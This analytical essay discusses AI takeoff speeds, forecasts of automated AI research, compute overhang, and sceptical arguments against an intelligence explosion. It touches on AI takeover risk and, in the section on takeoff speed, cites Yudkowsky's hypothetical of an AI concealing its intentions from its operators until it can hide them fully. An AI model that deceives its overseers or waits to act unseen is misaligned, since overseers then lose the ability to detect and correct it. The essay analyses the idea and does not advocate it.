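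Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the runs that matched the new figure, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The model is a weak guide to the exact month because its forecast had just been so wrong, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they could not firmly establish why. The simpler methods are better evidence, since they give similar dates without the model. But the revision depends on METR's report more than on anything else, and METR thought that the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

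### Clark's and Christiano's forecasts

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (May 2026) gave a probability of about 60 per cent that automated AI research would arrive by the end of 2028, and 30 per cent for 2027. He defined this as the point where "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Near the start of the essay, he instead gave a probability of "60%+" for an AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor".

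Clark argues that most AI research is routine work in which people make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. He says AI is already good at much of this. In one Anthropic test, models had to speed up the training program for a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Models did less well at turning raw language models into useful ones, scoring 25 to 28 per cent against 51 per cent for versions made by people. Clark thinks AI has not yet shown the creativity that some research requires, so his figure for 2027 is lower. If the forecast fails, he expects to conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

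This forecast covers what an AI will be able to do, but not how fast progress would then be. An AI might be able to train its successor alone but take longer than a team of people and AI would. In that case, the forecast would come true without shortening the time for safety work.

Paul Christiano had long argued against Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden takeoff. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation shortly before giving a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the first lecture by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

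A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the danger at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if development continued without slowing, a condition he did not attach to the first figure. He thought the risk of a takeover would be well above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed without serious precautions.

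Christiano's case shows that a gradual takeoff need not be distant or long. He also draws the practical conclusion that Yudkowsky avoided in 2001. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "they should stop that right now".

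These forecasts are less independent than they look. Clark and Davidson both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Christiano's predictions and the AI Futures Project's revision as reactions to the same METR report. If that report proves wrong, several of the most alarming forecasts of November 2026 will lose much of their support.

### What researchers and forecasters say when asked

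Field, Douglas and Krueger sought a wider range of opinion for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other technology companies and nonprofits. They were asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

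Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then at research. They disagreed about what would follow and when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers may know more because they see systems before release, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to work at these companies.

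Secrecy would affect how much warning others got. According to the study's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for internal use. The detailed results are more divided. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about AI able to speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it in-house and a fifth expected them to release it.

Field and colleagues found many of their participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through recommendations from other participants. The figure of 20 out of 25 therefore reflects the views of people who think about the subject, and is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The interviewers also defined automation loosely, as any AI that contributes meaningfully to the development of leading models, so participants could expect such systems without expecting them to replace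 researchers.

In METR's forecasting pilot, also from 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 8 per cent. Both figures now look too low, especially the superforecasters', because METR's central estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was already a doubling in speed, with a tripling at the top of its range. That estimate covers only one company, though, and the rest of the field may be moving more slowly.

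Sceptical forecasters have also moved a long way. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, debated Kokotajlo later that month. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 per cent. A year earlier, the experts had given the same chance as Erdil's to only a tripling of the pace.

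## The case that moving faster now makes the later change slower and safer

Some people accept that AI will bring an enormous change but deny that faster progress today makes that change less safe. They expect it to slow progress later, when researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying attention. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this case in 2023. Christiano had argued for part of it in 2018, and in 2023 he gave the clearest account of the tradeoff, though he concluded that it no longer favoured speed. The case combines a prediction that takeoff will be gradual, a worry about unused chips and a belief that people learn about safety mainly from real systems.

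### A slightly worse system comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He took 3 per cent annual growth as the starting point, a rate at which output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. Because the definition concerns the order of events, a "slow" takeoff could still be over in less than a decade.

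Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, since a worse version of almost anything is easier to build. The slightly worse AI would already have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power. Likewise, an AI that was somewhat worse at AI research would come first and would also improve itself, only more slowly. If so, there is no hidden threshold for the next advance to cross, and better AI today brings forward gradual change instead of sudden change.

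Economic history mostly supports Christiano. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but none since, so even the Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard. Estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, though, and Christiano acknowledged that nuclear weapons were a big exception to his rule.

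In a 2021 commentary on the essay, Yudkowsky objected that an AI with 95 per cent of the technology might not have even 10 per cent of the effect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added few new ideas to earlier AI but broke the trend in playing strength. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none that simply flew 80 per cent slower. Small differences in ability can also change what an AI has reason to do. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of its intentions from its operators should wait to act until it can hide all of them. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow by about 5 per cent a year until the sudden end, because he thought regulation would keep weaker systems from changing it much.

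Output may be a poor measure of takeoff even if Christiano is right about AI. According to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, AI could progress gradually and still have little effect on the economy until very late. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, 0.2 of them from AI, and AI output grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output rises from 100 to 105, then 126, then 309. It more than doubles in the third year without first doubling over a four-year period, so the takeoff counts as fast, although AI grew at the same rate throughout. Anyone watching only the economy would have had about a year's warning.

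Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His forecasts of November 2026 make a fast takeoff look more likely. World output is growing far more slowly than 19 per cent a year, the rate that would double it in four years. If superintelligence arrived in the next year or two and the economy then doubled within a year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. So far, AI itself has progressed gradually, which matters more for safety researchers than gradual economic growth because they study models.

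The case for moving faster now requires both that takeoff would be gradual if it started soon and that it would be faster if it started later. If it would be equally gradual whenever it started, a later start would leave more time for safety work. Supporters usually cite chips as the reason a later takeoff would be faster.

### The stock of chips

In OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman considered whether general AI would arrive soon or late, and whether the takeoff after it would be slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought "the safest quadrant" was an early arrival with a slow takeoff. He argued that an early arrival would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would leave less of a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that a new method could put to use at once.

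Suppose someone discovers how to run an AI researcher on 100 chips. If the world has 1 million chips, it can run 10,000 AI researchers. If the number of chips triples every year, it can run 30,000 a year later, 90,000 after two years and 270,000 after three. Now suppose the same discovery comes three years later, when the world has 27 million chips. The world then reaches 270,000 AI researchers on the same date, but it goes there from zero as fast as companies can install the software. The early discovery leaves three fewer years before the first AI researchers arrive, but it gives people three years to get used to a smaller number of them.

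The growth rate in this example is close to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. By early 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

But the example assumes that the chips arrive on schedule whatever happens to the software. If the first 10,000 AI researchers impress investors so much that the number of chips grows fivefold a year, the world has 27 million after about two years instead of three. The early discovery then shortens the time overall by a year, even before counting anything the AI researchers discover.

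Something similar may have happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year from 2024. Sixfold growth left quarterly additions 2.4 times as large as 2.5-fold growth would have, a difference that would take almost another year to make up at the slower rate. If the success of these models caused the whole surge, it brought the supply of chips forward by nearly a year, and OpenAI helped to enlarge the stock that Altman wanted to keep small. The true figure is probably lower, because the H100 chip was new and companies would have bought many of them anyway.

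Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for computing power. At that rate, the number of AI researchers that the world could run in the example would more than quadruple each year, so a late discovery would cause a larger jump than one would expect from the number of chips.

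Spending can't keep growing at this pace indefinitely. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Any further acceleration would require more borrowing or new investors. This gives Altman some support, since companies that have already spent most of what they can will find it harder to increase spending sharply again later.

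Using chips today does not remove the overhang, however. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced AI, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. If a new method made AI researchers valuable enough, companies could suddenly move millions of chips from other services to research, even if no chips were idle beforehand.

Another way to shrink the overhang is to slow the growth in chips. If the number of chips grew by only 50% a year, there would be 3.4 million at the time of the late discovery in the example instead of 27 million, enough for 34,000 AI researchers instead of 270,000. One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 forum post that reconstructs Altman's case, thought that chips would be easier to slow than software. Chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries,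 so a few participants could slow everyone down. The overhang is therefore a good argument against halting research while chip factories keep running, but not against slowing both.

The post also gives a reason for Altman's claim that coordination would get harder. In 2023 there were only a few leading developers, all Western and most openly concerned about safety. That advantage has shrunk. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai performed as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Altman was probably right that coordination would get harder, but the leading developers didn't use the early years to agree on a slowdown.

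Another commenter on the same post objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter still favoured acceleration, based on a comparison of two possible worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and safety is hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 1 per cent without acceleration and zero with it. In the other, overhangs matter and safety is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5 per cent to 50. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance is 25 per cent with acceleration and 3 per cent without it. Almost all of the difference comes from the 5 per cent figure, which is a guess. If that figure were 60 per cent, the average chance without acceleration would be about 30 per cent, which is higher than the 25 per cent with it.

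### Learning from systems in use

Altman stressed the value of experience. OpenAI planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that society would have more than one chance to get things right. People would discover the benefits and problems while the stakes were fairly low, and governments would have time to make rules. OpenAI also reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

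The history of the field supports this. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on making AI act as people intend, recalled that a few years earlier the most likely route to general AI had seemed to be training agents from scratch in games. Those agents would have optimized for simple scores and learned very little about human values. Language models, by contrast, contain a lot of knowledge about what people want, which Leike thought made them much easier to make safe. Some of the earlier safety work therefore addressed the wrong kind of system.

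But researchers also need time with each system, and faster progress gives them less of it. If a team needs a year to understand a model and a much better one appears every six months, its results will always be out of date. The value of studying real systems is a strong reason to let researchers study existing ones, but a weaker reason to build the next one sooner. Outsiders also learn little from systems that companies keep to themselves, and most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to do this more often.

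People may also fail to act on what they learn. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves. American regulators still moved slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He also feared that people would learn the wrong lesson from weak AI systems. If an AI partly understood what its operators would object to and avoided doing it, the operators might conclude that it was well behaved.

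Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping oil but promises to do everything right once climate change becomes a crisis. Such a company may wait for a kind of proof that never comes. OpenAI wrote that it would change its plans if the dangers of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits, and that developers might need to slow down at critical moments, but it did not say how anyone would recognise those moments. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* quotes a later essay in which Altman declared that "the takeoff has started". By his reasoning in 2023, extra time is most valuable during this period.

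### A year now for half a year later

Whether moving faster now is worthwhile depends on how much of the lost time is regained later and how much more valuable that later time is. In a 2023 forum comment, Christiano suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the whole timeline forward by only half a year. Companies also have to raise money, improve chips, train people and build products, and better AI speeds up these processes by less than a year.

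For example, suppose that AI good enough for useful safety research would arrive in 2030 and dangerous AI in 2034. Acceleration moves the first date to 2029 and the second to mid-2033. Researchers lose a year without useful systems and gain half a year with them. The gain offsets the loss if a year with useful systems is worth two years without them. If researchers gained only three months, a year with useful systems would have to be worth four without them.

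Christiano thought the difference in value could be much larger. He judged most of the safety community's work to be less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. At a ratio of ten to one, a little over five extra weeks later would make up for each year lost now.

Even so, Christiano thought that acceleration had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Before then, losing a year did little harm, because researchers had no comparable systems to study. He guessed that if GPT-3 had appeared in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018. Progress would then have been slower, because developers would already have found the easy improvements and started larger training runs. Society would have had more time to respond, and researchers would have done more good safety work. After GPT-3, the years lost to acceleration are valuable,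 and gaining half a year later may not make up for losing one now. Christiano was unsure about the date, and thought he might one day conclude that really good safety work had not started even by 2023 and that faster progress was still helping then.

The same reasoning favours delay more strongly as the danger gets closer. By November 2026 Christiano thought superintelligence might be a year away, so moving faster could gain very little time later. His call for companies to pause work on better algorithms is therefore consistent with his earlier view.

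The figure of half a year is a guess. A commenter on the post about Altman's case reached the same rate by assuming that better methods and better chips matter about equally, so that a six-month pause would lose three months later. A researcher at AI Impacts also guessed that faster progress now leads to slower progress later, but was cautious because, in unpublished data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. The researcher called this work "super preliminary", with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. If it is right, better methods now do not mean slower improvement in methods later, and any time gained has to come from the slow growth of chips and investment. The surge of 2023 suggests that chips and investment respond strongly to success, so half a year may be too high.

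Christiano's opponents in that exchange also rejected his assumption that AI would have taken much the same path anyway. They thought that GPT-2, and then GPT-3, had turned the field towards large general models, which they considered among the worse options for safety. They thought researchers might otherwise have developed smaller, more specialised systems. Like Leike, they believed that agents trained without language would have been worse still. But if specialised systems were a realistic alternative, early progress affected what kind of AI researchers built as well as when they built it.

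### Hurrying first and pausing later

Developers could also slow down deliberately once they had a dangerous system. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers a first phase that lasts until general AI is ready for release and a second in which developers hold it back. He expects moderate progress on safety in the first phase, because researchers cannot yet test and modify the system itself. Once they can, he assumes that safety progress will be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, close to its original pace for several years and very slow after that. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to hurry through the first phase and then pause for months or a few years.

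Safety is only part of his reason for hurrying. He considers only the interests of people alive today, of whom about 170,000 die every day. He assumes that superintelligence could raise their average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the choice were between launching it now and never launching it, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

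If safety work can reduce the risk, waiting may be better. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 0.025), m₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400, or about 0.0007) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. By the formula, the best time to launch is after eight months, when the risk that everyone dies is still about 19 per cent. Bostrom's other models add features such as less weight on the distant future, which lengthens the wait but rarely makes it very long.

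Someone who wanted only to avoid catastrophe would have no reason to hurry through the first phase unless it made a longer pause possible, since a slow first phase followed by a long pause would be safer than a fast one followed by the same pause. In the model, hurrying helps because people die during any delay, which limits the total delay worth accepting. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that he had planned to analyse the timing that minimises the risk to humanity's future but left it for later work. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

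The plan also depends on someone pausing. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, since such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which might cover the period of very rapid safety progress but not the year of fast progress after it. A longer pause would need competitors or governments to cooperate, and Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during it, progress could be explosive once the pause ended.

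## The case that no runaway improvement will follow

Most sceptics accept that AI speeds up AI research, but they reject premise 2, that progress then becomes much faster, or at least deny that it keeps accelerating. If they are right, faster research today takes only ordinary lead time from safety researchers. Those researchers could finish any late work after the threshold, unless AI was already dangerous enough by then to prevent it.

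### Thorstad and the burden of proof

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the fullest philosophical case against runaway improvement. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, and disputes only that it would then rapidly become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. Even exponential growth may be too slow for this. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, so most defenders of the hypothesis assume faster growth.

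He first argues that an implausible claim needs strong evidence, so its defenders must do more than show that explosive growth is possible. He then gives four reasons to doubt it. First, good ideas get harder to find. Second, a single stage that nobody can speed up limits the whole process. Third, chips are approaching physical limits, since the transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Fourth, exponential increases in computing power have produced at most linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

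Thorstad also answers the two best-known philosophical defences of runaway improvement. Chalmers assumed that more intelligent designers build proportionally better designers, and cited the gap between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing intelligent machines, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater skill at design.

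Bostrom's fastest scenario assumed that AI gets easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. His main historical evidence was the steady doubling of chip capacity, which he took to reflect roughly constant research effort. Thorstad correctly points out that the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the history of chips does not support Bostrom's assumption.

Safety researchers can run out of time even without runaway improvement. Thorstad compares AI with world population, which one model from 1960 projected to become infinite by 2026. Population is now expected to level off at around 11 billion, which he calls a relatively modest effect, but that is still almost seven times the population of 1900. To illustrate bottlenecks, he imagines speeding up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, which makes the whole at most ten times as fast. AI research at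 ten times its present pace would do a decade's work in a year, and safety work could fall far behind even if AI research never got any faster than that.

Thorstad gives good reasons not to be confident of an explosion, but even a one in ten chance of one would justify doing some safety work early. He suggests that if the danger is distant, today's safety work may not apply to later kinds of AI, and future generations will be richer and better informed. These are sensible reasons to wait if the threshold is distant, but his main arguments concern growth after the threshold and would be just as strong if it were two years away.

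### Chollet and the surroundings of intelligence

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that nobody can raise intelligence in isolation, because a brain also needs a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence, and a potential genius born 10,000 years ago would have had no books to learn from. Chollet thought that most of our ability to solve problems lies in books, computers and institutions. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the factory to make more.

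In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but thought that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He agreed that civilisation already improves its own tools, but judged that science had still advanced at a roughly linear pace. He expected civilisation to build superhuman AI over a long period, and did not expect that AI to build something greater by itself. On this view, premise 2 is false, and safety researchers can expect AI to keep improving at roughly its usual rate.

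Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky pointed out that these include problems with no pattern. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, you could learn nothing about the next toss from a thousand heads in a row. The real world has patterns, so some methods work on far more problems than others.

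Chollet had also argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power. Yudkowsky replied that the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket is no evidence about whether people can. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days.

AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and every game has a clear winner, so the program needed almost nothing from the outside world. AI research needs experiments, and their results are often ambiguous. A better reply to Chollet starts from his own premise that tools and colleagues make a mind capable. On that premise, an AI that writes better research software and works with thousands of copies of itself is improving its surroundings too. Its progress would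 be limited by whatever it couldn't improve, such as the supply of chips.

A bottleneck doesn't necessarily make the change small. Yudkowsky calls the assumption that it does "bounded, therefore harmless", and notes that a supernova is dangerous even though it isn't infinitely hot. He supposed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, because they would have to wait for experiments. They would still make fifty years of progress in one year.

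### Narayanan and Kapoor on how technology spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff. They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt the products each happen at their own pace, and they expect the full economic effect to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but left people in control. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal.

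Electricity shows why adoption can be slow. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out how to rebuild factories around electricity. Cotra and Narayanan discuss another reason for delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. The makers of a product such as a self-driving car can't fix its failures until they happen in the real world, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

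This bears on premise 4 as much as on premise 2. If AI gains influence over decades, people can correct its faults along the way, and most of the time for safety work comes after the threshold.

Slow adoption of AI across the economy does little to limit a self-improvement loop inside a laboratory, where a company can use its own new model at once. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes this distinction, arguing that models may improve faster even if their effects on society remain slow. Sales help pay for chips, but investors can supply the money long before most of the economy has adapted. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* adds that gradual effects at first don't imply that AI will behave like earlier technologies.

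Narayanan has since become more open to this possibility. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He thinks companies could achieve some form of self-improvement in the laboratory, but he denies that it would automatically produce humanlike AI, transform the economy or lead to superintelligence. AI does best at tasks with answers that a computer can check, so a self-improvement loop might make models faster and cheaper without making them more creative. A new medicine would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

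In September Narayanan said he expects people to keep doing the parts of research that nobody can specify as a task, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it lets them oversee the rest. He thinks control could break down in a fully closed loop, with no people in it, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or a limit on computing power. This is a change of emphasis from 2025. Even someone who doubts that an explosion will follow has reason to worry about this threshold, because if closing the loop endangers human control, anything that brings that moment nearer leaves less time to prepare for it.

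### Lambert on losses in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI models have become central to building their successors. But he argues that runaway improvement also requires that models be able to keep improving themselves, that each improvement lead to a bigger one, and that the process not lose efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three, and thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

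Progress can stay linear even as AI does more of the research, if growing complexity offsets the extra help. Suppose one round of research adds 10 points to an AI's score, and the better AI's help would raise the gain to 12 in the next round and 14 in the one after. If growing complexity wastes 2 of those points in the second round and 4 in the third, every round still adds 10.

Lambert describes several ways in which the gains from AI research agents are lost. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert recalls that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, the automatic search for better model designs, but it never changed his job. Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns, because a researcher gains a great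 deal from three or four, but few people can find worthwhile work for 30 or 40 every day, let alone 300. Similar models also tend to suggest similar ideas. People in the company still decide which projects get expensive computing power, though Lambert considers this a minor obstacle.

He therefore denies the runaway part of premise 2, but his forecast gives safety researchers little reassurance. He expects a few years of this kind of improvement, with "socially destabilizing changes", and thinks AI might become able to replace most remote workers.

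Finding work for 300 agents would be much less of a problem if an AI could plan the research and manage the others. Lambert expects AI managers to face the same problem, but he doesn't estimate how severe it would be. His case for linear progress also requires the losses to grow about as fast as the help from better AI. The frictions he describes are real, but they don't guarantee this. In the example, if only half of the extra points were wasted, the rounds would add 10, 11 and 12 points, and progress would accelerate.

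### How the predictions have fared

Of the sceptics' arguments, claims about what AI can't do have held up worst. In 2017 Chollet described AI systems as specialised in extremely narrow tasks, which is no longer true of language models. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of human science. By September he thought AI might soon overcome its limits in creativity and judgement, and he no longer based his argument on those limits.

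Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had kept growing exponentially. METR's measure of task length has done roughly that. His evidence from games also depends on the scale, because linear growth in chess ratings means exponential growth in the odds. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and one with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as many.

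There is also evidence against the claim that AI progress isn't accelerating. On 27 September, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) reported no signs of acceleration in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Less than six weeks later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical account, adds that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. If the estimate is right, progress at one leading company has not followed Lambert's straight line. But it doesn't refute Naam's main claim, because AI help could double the speed of research once without making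 it accelerate further.

Predictions about the wider economy have held up better. Narayanan notes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. In his group's tests of models spanning about two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

No company has closed the loop, so the central prediction, that a closed loop would not run away, remains untested. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached full self-improvement and that reaching it is not inevitable. OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". But some people who stress the limits of current models now expect rapid change. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they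 lack basic abilities to learn, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

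## Whether work on narrow systems brings general ones nearer

Premise 1, that research on today's AI brings closer an AI that can do AI research, needs a separate argument for narrow systems. A narrow project could bring such an AI closer in four ways: its methods may work elsewhere, its product may speed up AI research directly, its success may attract money and chips, and it may leave behind trained people and useful data. A project that does none of these does not bring such an AI closer, however impressive its results.

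### From Go to language models

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), an anniversary essay by the head of Google DeepMind, explains how it worked. AlphaGo first learned to predict plausible moves from the games of human experts. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training strengthened the strategies that won. This learning by trial, error and reward is called reinforcement learning. During a match, the program searched only the most promising sequences of moves.

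Each successor to AlphaGo needed less knowledge of a particular game. AlphaGo Zero started from random play instead of human games. AlphaZero applied the same approach to Go, chess and shogi, given only the rules. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019, did not need the rules either, because it learned its own model of each game to plan with. It also mastered Atari video games.

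It is harder to say how much of this went into today's language models. AlphaProof, which helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, combined language models with AlphaZero's learning and search. Hassabis writes that Google's latest general language models, the Gemini models, use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Google DeepMind says that current AI systems still use AlphaGo's ability to look ahead and plan. Neither specifies the techniques, and both accounts come from the company that built AlphaGo.

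Like AlphaGo, a language model usually learns first from human examples and then by reinforcement learning. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a training run in which the model makes eight attempts at each task, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Unlike AlphaGo, the model has no opponent and does not search through possible moves. The paper traces this approach through work on mathematics and instruction following, not through Go. Reinforcement learning is also decades older than AlphaGo. So AlphaGo probably contributed confidence in the general approach more than specific techniques, though companies may use more of its techniques in unpublished systems.

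In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, and tested it mainly on translation. It was less famous than AlphaZero but turned out to be a bigger step towards general AI, which few people at the time would have predicted. This supports Yudkowsky's point that nobody can be sure which narrow advance will matter.

### A tool that speeds up its own training

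Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system with one kind of job, rewriting a program so that it scores better. A person supplies a description of the problem, a first version of the program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the most promising versions go into the next request to the models.

AlphaEvolve sped up one important matrix calculation in Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the model's training time by 1 per cent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide, and simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip.

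These contributions are real but small. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, it improves by 1 per cent about every four days. The figures imply that the matrix calculation took only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast could not have shortened training by more than that. The saving in labour may matter more. Google DeepMind says optimising this kind of code now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort, and engineers can repeat that saving on many other problems.

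In this case, though, progress in general AI also helped narrow AI. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor specialised in matrix multiplication, but for four-by-four matrices it found improvements only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve, which builds on general language models, found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. AlphaEvolve then slightly sped up the training of general models.

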